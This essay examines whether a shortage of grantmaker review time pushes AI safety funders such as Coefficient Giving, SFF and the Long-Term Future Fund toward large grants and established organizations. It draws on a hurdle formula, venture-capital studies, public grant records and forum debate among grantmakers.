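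If reviewers can find more proposals by looking for them, a shortage of proposals can become a shortage of review time. lukeprog calls the supply of founders another bottleneck on creating new organizations, but says grantmakers can find more founders by spending longer on the search. A reviewer then has to choose between spending an hour on a $50,000 application and spending it looking for someone to run a $5 million organization.

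The 2023 post that McAleese was responding to described a reversal in AI safety funding. For several years, grantmakers had mostly said they had money left over and too few projects and people worth funding. Within a month or two, they had too little money instead. A recent round of Lightspeed Grants, for example, had received far more promising applications than it could fund. The post's author wasn't a grantmaker and was mostly passing on what grantmakers had said in conversation.

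According to *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, grantmakers had consistently said that most applicants asked for too little, but after the change a smaller request might have a better chance. This fits the formula. When a funder has plenty of money, adding $200,000 to a project it has already reviewed takes little extra time, so the addition only has to do slightly more good than keeping the money. When money is scarce, the same $200,000 has to do more good than the best project the funder would otherwise leave out. Scarce review time can therefore make individual grants larger, even if the funder supports the same organizations.

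Other people in the thread disagreed about whether the important shortage was of grantmakers or money. One had asked Open Philanthropy staff at a conference and heard that they had too few qualified grantmakers to hand out money fast enough. Another replied to McAleese that Open Philanthropy had publicly raised its funding bar after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose money had supported many AI safety projects. A funder short of money would raise its bar. Someone speaking for the LTFF said the fund could use more money at the time.

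These accounts are compatible if different funders had different shortages. McAleese acknowledged that the LTFF might be short of money and suggested that it ask Open Philanthropy for more. If the LTFF ran out of money before it ran out of reviewers' time, its small applicants were losing to other small applicants, and reviewers' preference for large grants mattered little. His argument would then apply better to Open Philanthropy, where a reviewer could choose between a $50,000 grant and a $5 million one.

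### The same pressure in venture capital

Like AI safety funders, venture capital firms have a few people choosing where to put a lot of money. They raise it from investors and use it to buy stakes in young companies. Dimov and Murray (2007), in *An Examination of the Determinants of the Incidence and Scale*, argue that each investment executive can handle only so many deals well. When a fund raises more capital without adding enough staff, its average deal has to grow. Small deals become impractical because they take far more of an executive's time than their share of the fund justifies.

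The two researchers tested part of this argument on 2,949 funds from 30 countries between 1962 and 2002. They looked at seed investments, which are usually small and go to companies that don't yet have a real product or organization. Seed investments made up a smaller share of investments in funds that had more capital for the same number of companies, and a larger share in funds that had more companies for the same capital. Both patterns held separately for American funds, European funds, and funds that specialized in early or late investments.

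This support is weaker than it first appears. Dimov and Murray had no direct count of each fund's staff, so they used its number of portfolio companies as a proxy. If two funds have backed the same number of companies, the one that invested more money must have made larger deals on average, so the finding that it made fewer seed investments partly restates the fact that seed investments are small. The pattern for portfolio companies also reversed among funds that had made at least one seed investment, where those with more companies made a smaller share of seed investments.

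Cumming and Dai (2011), in *Fund size, limited attention and valuation of venture capital backed firms*, conclude that venture capital funds do worse in some respects as they grow. They attribute this partly to limits on the number and quality of the people running the funds.

A venture capital firm typically charges its investors 1.5% to 2.5% of the committed money each year, so a larger fund brings in more income even if the firm hires nobody new. Grantmakers mostly lack this reason to let their funds outgrow their staff. *The Economics of Private Equity Funds* (Metrick, 2010) estimated from the records of 238 funds that about two-thirds of managers' expected revenue doesn't depend on how well the investments perform. Venture funds also usually have a fixed term, often ten years, to invest the money and return the proceeds, whereas a foundation that can't find enough reviewers can wait.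 The pressure to make larger deals should therefore be stronger in venture capital than in philanthropy.

Even so, some leading venture firms make seed investments. Dimov and Murray infer that they do so partly for market intelligence, since a firm with a stake in a very young company learns early about a new technology. A funder can also learn about a person or a line of research from a small grant, and can follow it with a much larger one if the work goes well. A reviewer who counts only the work that the first $50,000 pays for will underestimate the return, and may reject a grant that would have cleared even a hurdle of 6.

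## Why do organizations the funder already knows gain most?

Fixed review costs favor large grants, but they don't by themselves favor established organizations. If a respected research group and a team of three strangers each request $500,000, and each request takes 20 hours to review, both need the same return per dollar to justify the review. The strangers are at a disadvantage only if their request takes longer to review, is more likely to be refused, or can't grow as large.

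Suppose, using invented figures, that the respected group's request takes 8 hours to review and the strangers' takes 40. If an hour of review again costs $12,500, the respected group needs a return of 1.2 and the strangers need 2.0. The gap widens if the reviewer often rejects new teams after 40 hours. If only half of these investigations lead to a grant, those grants have to return 3.0 on average to make up for the time spent on the rejected teams.

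### What familiarity saves

Much of what a reviewer learns about an organization is still useful when it applies again. Open Philanthropy staff generally called grantees about every six months to discuss what was working, what wasn't, and what the grantee planned next. These calls were central to renewal decisions. By the end of a two-year grant, a reviewer may have had three or four calls with the grantee, and so has less left to find out.

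Past grantees can also have an easier way to apply. In 2024 and 2025, Coefficient Giving ran an open call for projects on AI governance, meaning the laws, policies and company practices that could reduce the risks of AI. Its *Request for Proposals* advised earlier grantees to contact the person who had handled their last request, and that person might direct them to a different process.

With a new team, the reviewer first has to judge the people. According to *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*, when grantmakers seriously consider a project and then reject it, it's usually because they don't think the applicant is a good fit for the work, though some of these rejections may come from poor vetting. A track record supplies much of the evidence of fit, so an applicant without one depends on how well a busy reviewer can judge a stranger.

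Coefficient's criteria for research projects in its call made this preference fairly explicit. It expected most successful projects to have a leader with a record of high-quality research, and generally preferred applicants who worked with an institution such as a think tank or academic lab. It was open to people without such a record if their project was especially promising and well defined, and suggested that they name experienced advisers. An institution or adviser can do some of the supervision the funder would otherwise have to do. Coefficient also counted evaluators' time among a project's costs.

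A track record helps less when an organization wants to do something new. For grants that an organization could spend as it liked, Coefficient set a higher standard and expected future plans to resemble past successes. It told organizations changing direction to apply for funding for a specific project instead.

Established organizations can often absorb more money too, because they already have managers, a payroll and people who know how to hire. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving reported that its staff had recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and a $68 million renewal over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. The renewal was more than twice what Coefficient had given Epoch in the previous four years.

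The funder behind the governance call typically preferred to start first-time grantees at $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years and consider a larger renewal later. A new group funded this way has to pass at least two reviews to reach a budget that a known group might get after one. But some established groups can't use more money. The Long-Term Future Fund gave the AI research nonprofit Ought only $10,000 because the fund's managers understood that hiring limited Ought more than money did, according to the fund's *November 2018* (2018).

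A known organization is probably also easier to defend to busy senior colleagues. Someone who recommends a team that wastes the money may look careless if the team was unknown, but less so if many other people also thought well of it. This argument is based on incentives, and nobody seems to have measured the effect. The effect should be smaller at Coefficient now, because a typical grant there needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator.

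Personal networks save time by supplying references. When the LTFF also funded three new or smaller projects in November 2018, its managers mentioned private knowledge of the participants in one, earlier discussions with the founder of another, and direct dealings with some of the organizers of the third. A grantee of another program thought they had probably won their grant largely because the staff knew them from a successful conference. In both cases the reviewers knew the people rather than an organization, so a newcomer who knows the right people can have much of the advantage of an established group.

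### The 2019 argument about vetting

Grantmakers and applicants argued about this in 2019, when the field was much smaller. *EA is vetting-constrained*, an anonymous forum post, was about effective altruism (EA), a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has supplied much of the money for AI safety. The author estimated that at least 10 to 20 young organizations could use EA money and unemployed talent, and personally knew at least five of their founders.

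The post considered two explanations for why new groups weren't getting money. Grantmakers might think the groups weren't good enough, or they might have too few staff to tell. A grantmaker who can't check a new group in time will find it safest to wait or to fund an established one. The author suspected that both explanations were partly right, but doubted that every established organization was doing better work with its next dollar than every new one.

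The author called the evidence anecdotal. One funder rejected a startup after an interview, saying it lacked the expertise to evaluate the project and so relied more on references. Another startup approached at least four funders, three of which deferred to the fourth. The fourth said at one point that it lacked the capacity to review the application properly. It postponed its decision from November to December, then until after the holidays, and still hadn't answered when the author wrote. The author also quoted 80,000 Hours, which listed a lack of grantmakers able to vet projects among the reasons donors didn't give more. The author thought EA Funds was mostly making safe bets that needed little vetting.

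The startups' stories show how a shortage of reviewers could push funders toward familiar names, but we can't tell from them how often this happened. The author also had a stake in the matter, and stayed anonymous to avoid harming projects that the criticized funders might support. And a funder may blame its own lack of time because that seems kinder than telling applicants it thinks their project is weak.

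Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy replied that the post was roughly right, but that vetting wasn't quite the problem. Funders had already made some of the easiest grants, and the next ones took more effort. Sometimes the case was confusing, the funder didn't know the people, or the team was inexperienced and needed advice. Sometimes the funder thought the team was working on the wrong thing, and the two sides had to talk until one changed its mind. Funders also had to go out and find some projects themselves. Zabel suspected that lowering the bar for funding would be bad for the world, though she couldn't easily explain why, and she wanted more experienced grantmakers and mentors.

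In the hurdle formula, the shortage of reviewers raises λ, the value of each hour, and the problem Zabel describes raises h, the hours per grant. New teams lose out either way, but the remedies differ. More people to check applications would ease a shortage of vetting, but they might not be able to help an inexperienced founder turn a vague idea into a workable plan. Hours spent advising can improve the project, so they may raise its return as well as the time spent on review.

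In another reply, Jan Kulveit of the Future of Humanity Institute thought the scarcest resource was the time of senior experts with good judgment. He wrote that adding staff at the funders would help less than people expected, because the funders would still have to consult those experts about ambitious projects. A commenter objected that venture capitalists are seldom leading experts in the fields they invest in and rely heavily on the strength of the founders. If AI safety funders do the same, they need fewer experts but have even more reason to prefer people they know.

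Denise Melchin, who managed the EA Meta Fund, reported no shortage of vetting. The fund supports organizations that build the EA movement, and its earlier grantees had all come through the managers' personal networks. When it first took applications, it received far fewer than she expected and funded perhaps a quarter of them. She thought her part of the field needed more mentoring and outreach, though other parts might differ. A year later the fund was still getting only about 12 applications a round.

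A later forum post, *The EA movement has a lot of money*, drew a bleak lesson from these replies. It advised people to spend 15 years becoming experts, run small projects elsewhere, and then come back, rather than keep trying without success. Someone who follows this advice will be much easier to vet, but the field has to do without their project in the meantime.

EA Grants, the Centre for Effective Altruism's program for small projects, had the same problem in an earlier trial round. A staff member said it couldn't interview more people mainly because of limited staff time, not a lack of money. Interviews matter most for unknown applicants, so cutting interviews probably hurts newcomers more than people with a reputation.

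### What EA Funds paid out in 2018 and 2019

To support the claim about safe bets, *EA is vetting-constrained* pointed to a set of grants from August 2018. EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018) confirms that all the money in that payout went to established groups. Nick Beckstead, who managed both the LTFF and the Meta Fund, paid out everything in them, about $1.44 million, to five organizations:

- the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI safety
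- the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches people to reason better
- the career advisers 80,000 Hours
- Founders Pledge, which encourages entrepreneurs to give to charity
- the Centre for Effective Altruism, which ran EA Funds and planned to use part of its grant for a new project.

Beckstead thought money limited these groups' work much less than it used to. He suggested they spend the grants on things that save staff time, such as better electronics or childcare. He set the amounts roughly in proportion to staff size, so larger organizations generally got more. He referred donors to write-ups by Open Philanthropy, where he also worked, for his opinions of the five groups.

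Finding new projects for EA Funds took time Beckstead could have spent on Open Philanthropy's much larger budget. He said at the time that he had concentrated on Open Philanthropy because it had more money available. Reusing Open Philanthropy's research let him pay out $1.44 million from EA Funds with little extra work. He said he also favored established groups because he had found fewer new organizations he wanted to fund than he expected, and he hoped that EA Grants and another funder would support them.

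New managers then took over the LTFF, and its grants changed quickly.

| LTFF payout | Total | To established organizations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | $917,000 | $917,000 | 100% |
| November 2018 | $95,500 | $50,000 | 52% |
| April 2019 | $875,150 | at least $250,000 | at least 29% |

In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), grants to CFAR, MIRI and Ought total $250,000. Many of the other grants that month went to individuals.

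The new managers were still short of time in November, when they rushed to finish before the end-of-year giving season. They couldn't properly evaluate many applications that looked promising, so they left about $24,500 unspent. But they didn't give all the money to MIRI. A fund's preference for familiar organizations evidently depends partly on its managers and on what else they could do with their time. Three payouts are too few to separate those causes, especially since the fund changed its managers and introduced an application round at the same time.

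### New organizations that begin with the funder

Scarce review time doesn't always lead funders to renew old grants. Coefficient Giving has moved staff toward creating more new organizations, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* made more proactive grantmaking a goal for 2026.

By October 2024, the governance call had received more applications than the staff could handle. Coefficient kept it open but warned that it would now reject some proposals it would previously have investigated further. In January 2026 it closed the call so that staff could spend more time looking for critical gaps and filling them. lukeprog wrote that his team would have preferred to have enough staff to keep the call open as well.

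According to *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a recruitment post from late 2025, Coefficient and other funders received no promising applications for most of the work they wanted done, including policy work in neglected countries and tools for detecting dangerous AI behavior. The team was hiring recruiters to look for founders and offered $5,000 for a successful referral.

Active grantmaking takes a lot of staff time, but it can make sense even for a funder short of staff if the new organizations are large and fill important gaps. Suppose finding a founder and starting an organization takes 400 hours, again at $12,500 an hour. A $10 million grant to that organization needs a return of 1.5. A $50,000 renewal that takes 8 hours needs 3.0, so a large new organization can be a better use of time than a small grant to an existing grantee. If the new organization needs only $200,000,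 however, the required return rises to 26. Funders who create organizations therefore have a strong reason to create large ones.

Coefficient's recent grants fit this pattern. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization led by the veteran AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving. Just 12 days after first talking with Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient also approved an initial $10 million to help him start an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Tsimerman has won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. Both organizations were new, but neither founder needed the vetting a stranger would, evidently because a reputation earned elsewhere can replace a history of grants.

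While he was recruiting, lukeprog wrote that much of his team's success with new organizations had come from people outside its immediate networks, though he named none of them. Aaron Scher replied in a comment that he expected active grantmaking to be very hard and would want much more evidence that it worked before joining a team that relied on it.

New organizations still appear under this approach, but more of them start from a gap that the funder's staff have identified. The founder keeps some influence, since Coefficient Giving says it reshapes these projects around the founder's strengths and views. But if the staff overlook a problem, they won't look for someone to solve it, whereas an open call lets an outsider point it out. Coefficient partly reopened that route with Project Tailwind, although that call is for exceptional people with ambitious plans.

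### Renewals that change the plan

Some renewals still need careful review. Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter on lukeprog's post, expected grants to organizations such as MATS and Redwood to involve little more than reading their plans and signing off. A Coefficient grantmaker who posts as cb replied that some renewals go through very quickly, but that others deserve more time. Reviewers may question the strategy, suggest a new area of work or help with an important hire. One of cb's colleagues had worked closely with Heron AI Security on a shortlist of urgent security problems, which led to new programs at Heron.

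Coefficient also asks grantees how they could use more money, and says its grantmakers encouraged both Redwood and Epoch to propose bigger plans. Time spent on a renewal can therefore make the grant larger. Even if Epoch's $68 million renewal had taken 200 hours, reviewers would have granted $340,000 per hour of work. Established organizations can keep their advantage even when renewals take a lot of work, if the grants are large enough.

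A funder may still be slow to answer organizations it knows. lukeprog wrote that some good grantees were waiting in Coefficient's queue because nobody had time to investigate their renewal or expansion. Others had recently found uses for more money, but Coefficient had funded them not long before and couldn't check such claims from every grantee every few months.

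## Do funders' records show the effect, and is scarce review time the cause?

AI safety funders make grants of very different sizes. In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (updated January 2025), Stephen McAleese calculated that the median AI safety grant was about $257,000 at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), $100,000 at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and $25,000 at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). The means were much higher, at $1.67 million for Open Philanthropy and $274,000 for SFF.

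These figures are out of date. They cover grants going back to each funder's early years, and they may include few from 2024, which parts of the text still describe as the coming year. They also compare funders with different aims. The LTFF existed largely to make small grants, so its low median isn't evidence for or against an effect of review costs. If scarce review time pushes a funder toward large grants, its own grants should get larger as its money grows faster than its staff, and checking this requires records from at least two dates.

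### Grant sizes in 2025

The *AI safety funder bulletin* has more recent totals. Dividing the money by the number of grants gives each funder's mean.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants | Mean grant | AI safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 226 | $1.77 million | 70 |
| SFF | $35 million | 89 | $393,000 | 8 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 27 | $370,000 | 2 |
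| Manifund | $6 million | 234 | $26,000 | 1 |

Schmidt Sciences mostly funds academics. Manifund is an online platform where independent "regrantors" choose many of the projects, so it can make 234 grants with one staff member. It made about 41% of the grants in the table with just over 1% of the money.

The Coefficient figures cover only public grants from two of its funds, and the staff numbers are from the summer of 2026. Some money may be counted twice because funders sometimes give to each other.

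### Did grants grow as money outran staff?

Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending grew almost sixfold between 2022 and 2025, but its mean grant grew by only about a third, from $1.3 million to $1.77 million. Most of the increase in spending came from the number of grants, which more than quadrupled from the 53 that McAleese counted in 2022.

Coefficient's staff grew much more slowly. Using archived team pages, Hazell found that the team running its programs on catastrophic risks, which include biosecurity as well as AI, grew to roughly double its size or slightly more between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. If each grant had taken as many hours as before and each person had spent the same hours on grants, the mean grant would have had to reach $3 million or more. Instead, each person made about twice as many grants. The staff may have spent more of their time on grants, or the reviews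 may have become shorter. Shorter reviews would fit Hazell's impression that AI safety funders now investigate less rigorously.

The grants grew, as the model predicts, but much less than they would have if review time per grant were fixed. The comparison is also rough, because the two counts use different definitions of AI safety, neither adjusts for inflation, and a mean can rise while the typical grant stays the same.

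The figures for 2026 will be a harder test. Coefficient would need to make about 565 grants, or eight per current staff member, to give out the expected $1 billion and keep its mean grant at $1.77 million. If it made only 226 grants again, the mean would be $4.4 million.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes its grants by name, so its records show more. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists 88 recommendations with a median of about $240,000. The 29 recommendations below $150,000 make up a third of the list but receive only 7% of the money, while the eight of $1 million or more receive a third of it. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, about 86% of the money went to AI.

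The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (2023) list for the second half of 2023 looks very different, with 118 names and a median of only about $74,000. But it includes Lightspeed Grants, a separate program that gave many small sums to individuals and had the same main donor, Jaan Tallinn. Without the Lightspeed money, 34 recommendations remain, with a median of about $188,000. Most of the apparent rise in SFF's median therefore occurs because the later list doesn't include a small-grants program.

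The evaluators also had more money to place in 2025. Excluding Lightspeed, six of them recommended $9.2 million in late 2023, about $1.5 million each. In 2025, twelve recommended $34.3 million, about $2.9 million each. The number of grants per evaluator rose from just under six to just over seven, and the mean grant rose from $269,000 to $390,000. This roughly matches the formula's prediction for when money grows faster than review time.

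The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also changed its calendar, which alone could account for the larger grants. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists two main rounds in 2023. SFF held only one in 2025, so a group may have needed its grant to last twice as long. SFF had also set its 2023 amounts after seeing what Lightspeed gave, and some of its own grants were small top-ups.

SFF's records also give some idea of how much of its money goes to past grantees. At least 21 of its 88 recommendations in 2025 went to organizations or people on the 2023 list. Those recommendations totaled $12.8 million, or 37% of the money, and averaged $610,000, compared with $321,000 for the rest. The true share for past grantees must be higher, because this comparison leaves out every other round.

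SFF clearly gave larger grants to familiar groups, but it didn't fund only them or only large organizations. Three of its 2025 recommendations, each between $202,000 and $258,000, were for research led by a single named person. At least one of these researchers, James Payor, was also on the 2023 list.

### What grantmakers report

Grantmakers can describe the failed applications that a list of grants leaves out. Hazell gives the most direct account, describing plausible proposals that Coefficient rejected or delayed for lack of staff time. He found it especially hard to turn people down for that reason.

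Hazell's team also had a steady supply of promising ideas for new projects that nobody seriously explored. He found that even a week spent looking into a neglected area could turn up exciting things to fund.

His testimony is good evidence that Coefficient was short of review time. He saw the problem firsthand, and he was describing a failing of an organization he still admires. But he was also trying to persuade readers to become grantmakers, and he doesn't say how many proposals failed for lack of review time or how large they were. If reviewers were just as likely to run out of time for a $2 million request as for a $50,000 one, the shortage would have kept good projects from being funded without favoring large grants.

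*We're building grantmaking.ai*, a post about a new funding database, describes Coefficient, Longview and SFF as especially well suited to larger grants, repeat grantees and opportunities already in their networks, and says that many smaller projects fall below their threshold. The people building the database hope to serve those smaller projects, so they have an interest in saying that the larger funders miss them.

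### Why do good groups still have funding gaps?

In May 2026, Scott Alexander challenged the claim that a shortage of reviewers was holding up Coefficient's money. He told lukeprog that five groups could each absorb another $10 million: MATS, the research groups Palisade, Apollo and METR, and the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI. He offered the list as a quick illustration and hadn't thought each case through.

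Alexander also pointed to SFF, which hires evaluators for a month or two. These evaluators, who may not have six years' experience in AI safety, direct millions of dollars to groups like these because the groups seem good and need money. Alexander argued that if this works, Coefficient should be able to do the same, and if grantmaking is too hard to do this way, SFF may be doing more harm than good. Alexander couldn't see how SFF could be useful while Coefficient was begging for grantmakers and these groups still weren't fully funded.

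Alexander was himself one of SFF's twelve evaluators in 2024, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

Muehlhauser replied with four reasons why Coefficient might think well of a group and still leave it with a funding gap. Two concern review time. Renewals and expansions wait in a queue, and new needs can arise too soon after the last grant for staff to check them. The other two are that a group may fall short of Coefficient's funding bar, or may want to rely less on Coefficient when money from other donors is harder to find. He didn't say how common any of the four was, so we can't tell from his answer how much of the gap more reviewers would close. Another commenter, Julia Wise, pointed out that Coefficient had already funded almost all of Alexander's five, most of them within the past year. Coefficient evidently hadn't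 overlooked these groups, though they may well have wanted more money.

Known organizations that want large sums also wait in the queue, which is odd because under the model a busy reviewer would deal with them first. If an hour of review costs $12,500 and a $10 million expansion takes 40 hours to review, the expansion only has to do 5% more good per dollar than money kept for later. A funder that leaves it in the queue may doubt that it would do that much more good. Or its staff may be working on something they consider even more valuable, or may not be prioritizing very carefully.

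Muehlhauser expected new hires on his team to spend most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking, which supports the idea that staff had more valuable work to do. The speed of SFF's evaluators suggests that judging ordinary applications doesn't require a large permanent staff. But they mostly respond to applications, so their speed doesn't show that Coefficient could do strategy and active grantmaking as quickly.

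SFF's pace is respectable. Its 2025 evaluators recommended $2.9 million each, and if the work took a month or two, as Alexander describes, that is $1.4 million to $2.9 million a month. Muehlhauser's figure of $30 million in a new grantmaker's first year comes to $2.5 million a month. But SFF's speed doesn't show that its grants were good. Muehlhauser knew things about some SFF grantees that made him doubtful, and he wondered whether evaluators with more time and context would have funded them. He also said that many others were previous Coefficient grantees he was happy to fund generously.

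A shortage of money at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and a shortage of time at Coefficient would explain much of Alexander's puzzle. After the 2025 round, SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) shared its evaluators' recommendations for funding beyond what Tallinn was giving, in the hope that other donors would provide it. The evaluators had evidently found more good uses for money than he was paying for. Giving Alexander's five groups $10 million each would have cost more than the entire round. Four of the five were on SFF's list that year, for about $2.8 million in total, over half of it conditional on their raising money elsewhere.

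SFF's finances don't seem to have changed much since. SFF said it planned to give $20 million to $40 million across its 2026 rounds. Its *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* estimates $10 million to $20 million for the main track, which had six evaluators. That is $1.7 million to $3.3 million per evaluator, about the same as in 2025.

Muehlhauser's doubts about some of SFF's choices partly explain why Coefficient didn't pay for the projects SFF couldn't afford. Checking those choices would take review time, but the need to check them comes from a disagreement about quality, which more reviewers might only confirm.

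### How busy are the grantmakers?

Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter, tried to test the shortage by comparing the number of AI safety workers with the number of grantmakers. He extrapolated from McAleese's estimates to about 1,400 full-time workers and divided by about 50 grantmakers, which gave 28 workers per grantmaker. If an organization has about ten workers, a figure he got by asking the AI model Claude, each grantmaker would cover only about three organizations. Abramovitch thought a grantmaker should be able to handle many more. He added that many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and don't need grants.

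The Coefficient grantmaker who posts as cb thought 1,400 was probably too low but objected mainly to the ratio, because the more relevant number is how many people could be working in AI safety if someone funded them. Part of a grantmaker's job is to bring such people in, so the number of current workers depends partly on how many grantmakers there are. Coefficient was finding it harder to evaluate or create opportunities than to pay for them.

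Abramovitch wasn't convinced. He said that if there were one grantmaker for every worker, everyone would agree that some grantmakers should do something else. The number of people who could work in AI safety also has no obvious limit, so we can't use it to judge how many grantmakers are enough. If money was plentiful and good opportunities were scarce, perhaps some grantmakers should create opportunities by doing the work themselves.

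Both have a point, but neither ratio measures how much reviewing there is to do. That depends partly on the number of applications and on how researchers are grouped. Thirty researchers at one organization may need a single grant every two years, while thirty independent researchers may need thirty grants a year.

Coefficient's numbers are more informative, and they partly support Abramovitch. Its 226 public grants in 2025 come to about three for each of its 70 AI safety staff. If all 70 spent 1,200 hours a year on grants, as in the earlier example, each grant would have taken about 370 hours. Hardly any review can have taken that long. Some of the 70 must do other jobs, the team was probably smaller in 2025, and the count leaves out private grants. Even so, staff must spend a lot of time on work other than judging the proposals Coefficient eventually funds, such as turning down other proposals,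 setting strategy, advising grantees, and searching for founders.

These numbers also lower the return a small grant needs. The earlier required return of 6.0 for a $50,000 grant assumed that a reviewer places $30 million a year, or $25,000 an hour. Coefficient's expected $1 billion for 2026 is about $14 million for each of the 70 staff, or $12,000 an hour. With the other assumptions unchanged, the grant would need a return of about 3.4. With the $400 million from 2025, it would need about 2.0. Both estimates may be too low for an actual reviewer, because they are based on all 70 staff, some of whom may not review grants.

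The shortage also depends on how Coefficient hires. It received more than 1,500 applications for the jobs Muehlhauser was advertising and for biosecurity roles, according to what appears to be a rejection email posted by an anonymous commenter. Muehlhauser had earlier extended the deadline because too few people had applied. He said Coefficient wouldn't hire anyone below its standard for the job. Hazell says funders are understandably cautious about who gets influence over large sums, but that Coefficient has probably made mistakes by hiring too slowly.

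If Hazell is right about the mistakes, some of the shortage comes from Coefficient's own choices. The shortage would still affect applicants the same way, because a reviewer with a full queue has to choose between large and small requests.

### Are strong applicants scarcer than reviewers?

Aaron Scher asked in July 2026 what would count as evidence that a funder needs more grantmakers, since almost everyone thinks they need more staff. His answer depends on whether money and strong applicants are plentiful.

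If money and strong applicants are both plentiful, existing staff can set a fairly low bar and fund a lot of projects. A funder might still hire more staff, because there would be more applications to handle and a careless grant could do harm. If strong applicants are plentiful but money is short, grantmakers have to choose carefully, but a few grantmakers may be enough. If both are short, the grantmakers might do more good by raising money or doing AI safety work themselves.

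Scher thought Coefficient had plenty of money but few obviously strong applicants. More reviewers would then have little to review, and would help only if active grantmaking could produce good new projects, which he doubted. He suggested putting more into ordinary efforts to bring people into the field instead. He described his comment as hurried.

Coefficient lacks promising applications for much of the work it wants done, which supports him. But Hazell remembers plausible proposals stuck in the queue. Both could be right, because a funder can have many decent applications about AI policy and none from anyone able to start a security company.

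Whether Coefficient describes this as a shortage of founders or of reviewers makes little difference to a small applicant with a decent proposal, because staff still spend the hours they could have given the proposal on looking for founders. But the distinction matters a great deal for deciding what to do. If good founders are rare however long staff look for them, extra grantmakers will add little, and staff might do more good by spending some of their search time on the applications already waiting.

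Jay K replied that active grantmaking has already had some successes and listed several possible examples. Jay K was also unsure whether Scher had picked the right situation, and thought strong applicants might be plentiful after all. If so, Jay K argued, a funder couldn't just lower its bar and fund every applicant, because it would still have to keep its overhead acceptable to donors, protect its reputation, and handle the legal work for each grant. This would restore part of the case for more staff, although some of them would be lawyers and administrators.

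Caleb Parikh, who ran the LTFF, doubts that a lack of "evaluator hours" is the largest obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. He puts more weight on whether people in AI safety can notice important things that others have missed and act on them. He thinks full-time grantmaking is a poor way to develop that insight, so the LTFF relied mainly on people who spent most of their time on research, policy or running organizations.

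Unlike Muehlhauser and Hazell, Parikh wasn't trying to recruit grantmakers. He was explaining why he and his colleagues had found better uses for their time, so he had his own reason to think that evaluation mattered less. But he makes an exception for small grants like those the LTFF made, which he says benefit greatly from people who can concentrate on getting through them and working with the operations staff. Review time could therefore be a serious obstacle for a person who needs $40,000 even if it is a minor one for a funder trying to spend billions.

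### Other reasons for large grants

Even if review time is scarce, grants could be large for other reasons. The simplest is that AI safety organizations have grown. The first MATS program had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now takes about 100 people at a time and runs more than once a year, so it would need much larger grants even from a funder with unlimited reviewers. Growth explains larger renewals, but it can't explain why a funder would turn away a new applicant who wants $50,000.

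Large grants also often cover several years. McAleese mentions one of $11 million over five years to CHAI, an AI safety center at the University of California, Berkeley. A grantee may want a long grant so that it can offer people secure jobs, and a reviewer may want one to avoid repeating the review every year. The size of a grant alone doesn't show which of them wanted it to be long. Dividing each grant's amount by its number of years would at least show whether funders are paying organizations more per year.

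Hazell says a funder's firm preferences can also stop a grantmaker from supporting something they believe in, although he rarely found this a serious problem. At SFF, Tallinn publishes his priorities and can adjust the final amounts. SFF also warns that some recommended grants may never go ahead if they are logistically difficult or take too much of his time. This obstacle would come from administrative work after the evaluators have finished, so more evaluators wouldn't remove it.

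A funder's rules can also change the size of its grants. In 2025, SFF began to offer matching pledges, which pay out only if the group raises money from other donors. Applicants who accepted one got a boost in the calculation that sets the amounts. The 29 groups with a pledge had a median recommendation of $378,000, compared with $240,000 for the whole list. But larger groups may have been more willing to accept a pledge because they already had other donors. In either case, the evaluators' workload had little effect on the difference.

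Finally, funders may give more to established organizations because they think those organizations do better work. Muehlhauser's team tries to expand the best performers, which is sensible if those organizations can keep up their quality as they grow. This explanation is the hardest to separate from scarce review time, because a funder learns how good a group is by spending time on it. If an unknown team looks weaker to a reviewer, it may be weaker, or the reviewer may not have looked for long enough to see its strengths.

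Better-known groups aren't always a better use of a funder's money. Hazell believes that several of the field's most important organizations began with small, speculative grants from Coefficient. But he picked the successes, and we can't tell how well such grants do on average without also counting the ones that led nowhere.

### Records that could settle it

The most useful record would be a log of every application, with the amount requested, the applicant's history with the funder, the hours each reviewer spent, and the reason for the decision. If scarce review time is the cause, the funder should reject small requests without a full review more often than large ones. This gap should shrink after the funder hires reviewers and grow after it receives a lot of new money. If small projects are just weaker, they should do badly even after a full review.

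Funders could publish much of this without naming applicants. They could also say how often each of Muehlhauser's four reasons applies. A commenter, Larks, suggested that Muehlhauser tell SFF which reasons applied to particular groups. That would help SFF and anyone studying the question.

Researchers could already use public lists of grants to test some of the other explanations. If grants have grown because organizations have, renewals should be getting larger while first grants to new groups stay about the same size. If first grants are also growing, or are disappearing, organizational growth can't be the full explanation. SFF offers an unusually clean comparison, because it had twelve evaluators in both 2024 and 2025 while the money in its main round rose from $19.9 million to $34.9 million. The model predicts larger grants in the second year, unless the evaluators worked longer or spent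 less time on each grant.

Coefficient and Longview could test for donors' preferences by comparing the grants that the same staff recommend to different donors. If one donor's grants are consistently larger, the difference can't come from the reviewers' workload.

The best test of the hurdle would compare grants that barely won approval. If a small grant has to do two or three times as much good per dollar to win approval, a funder's weakest small grants should turn out much better per dollar than its weakest large ones. If they turn out about the same, small applicants face no extra hurdle. Nobody can measure the good done by AI safety research very precisely, but a funder that scores its grants when it makes them could score them again two years later to see which ones it had underrated.

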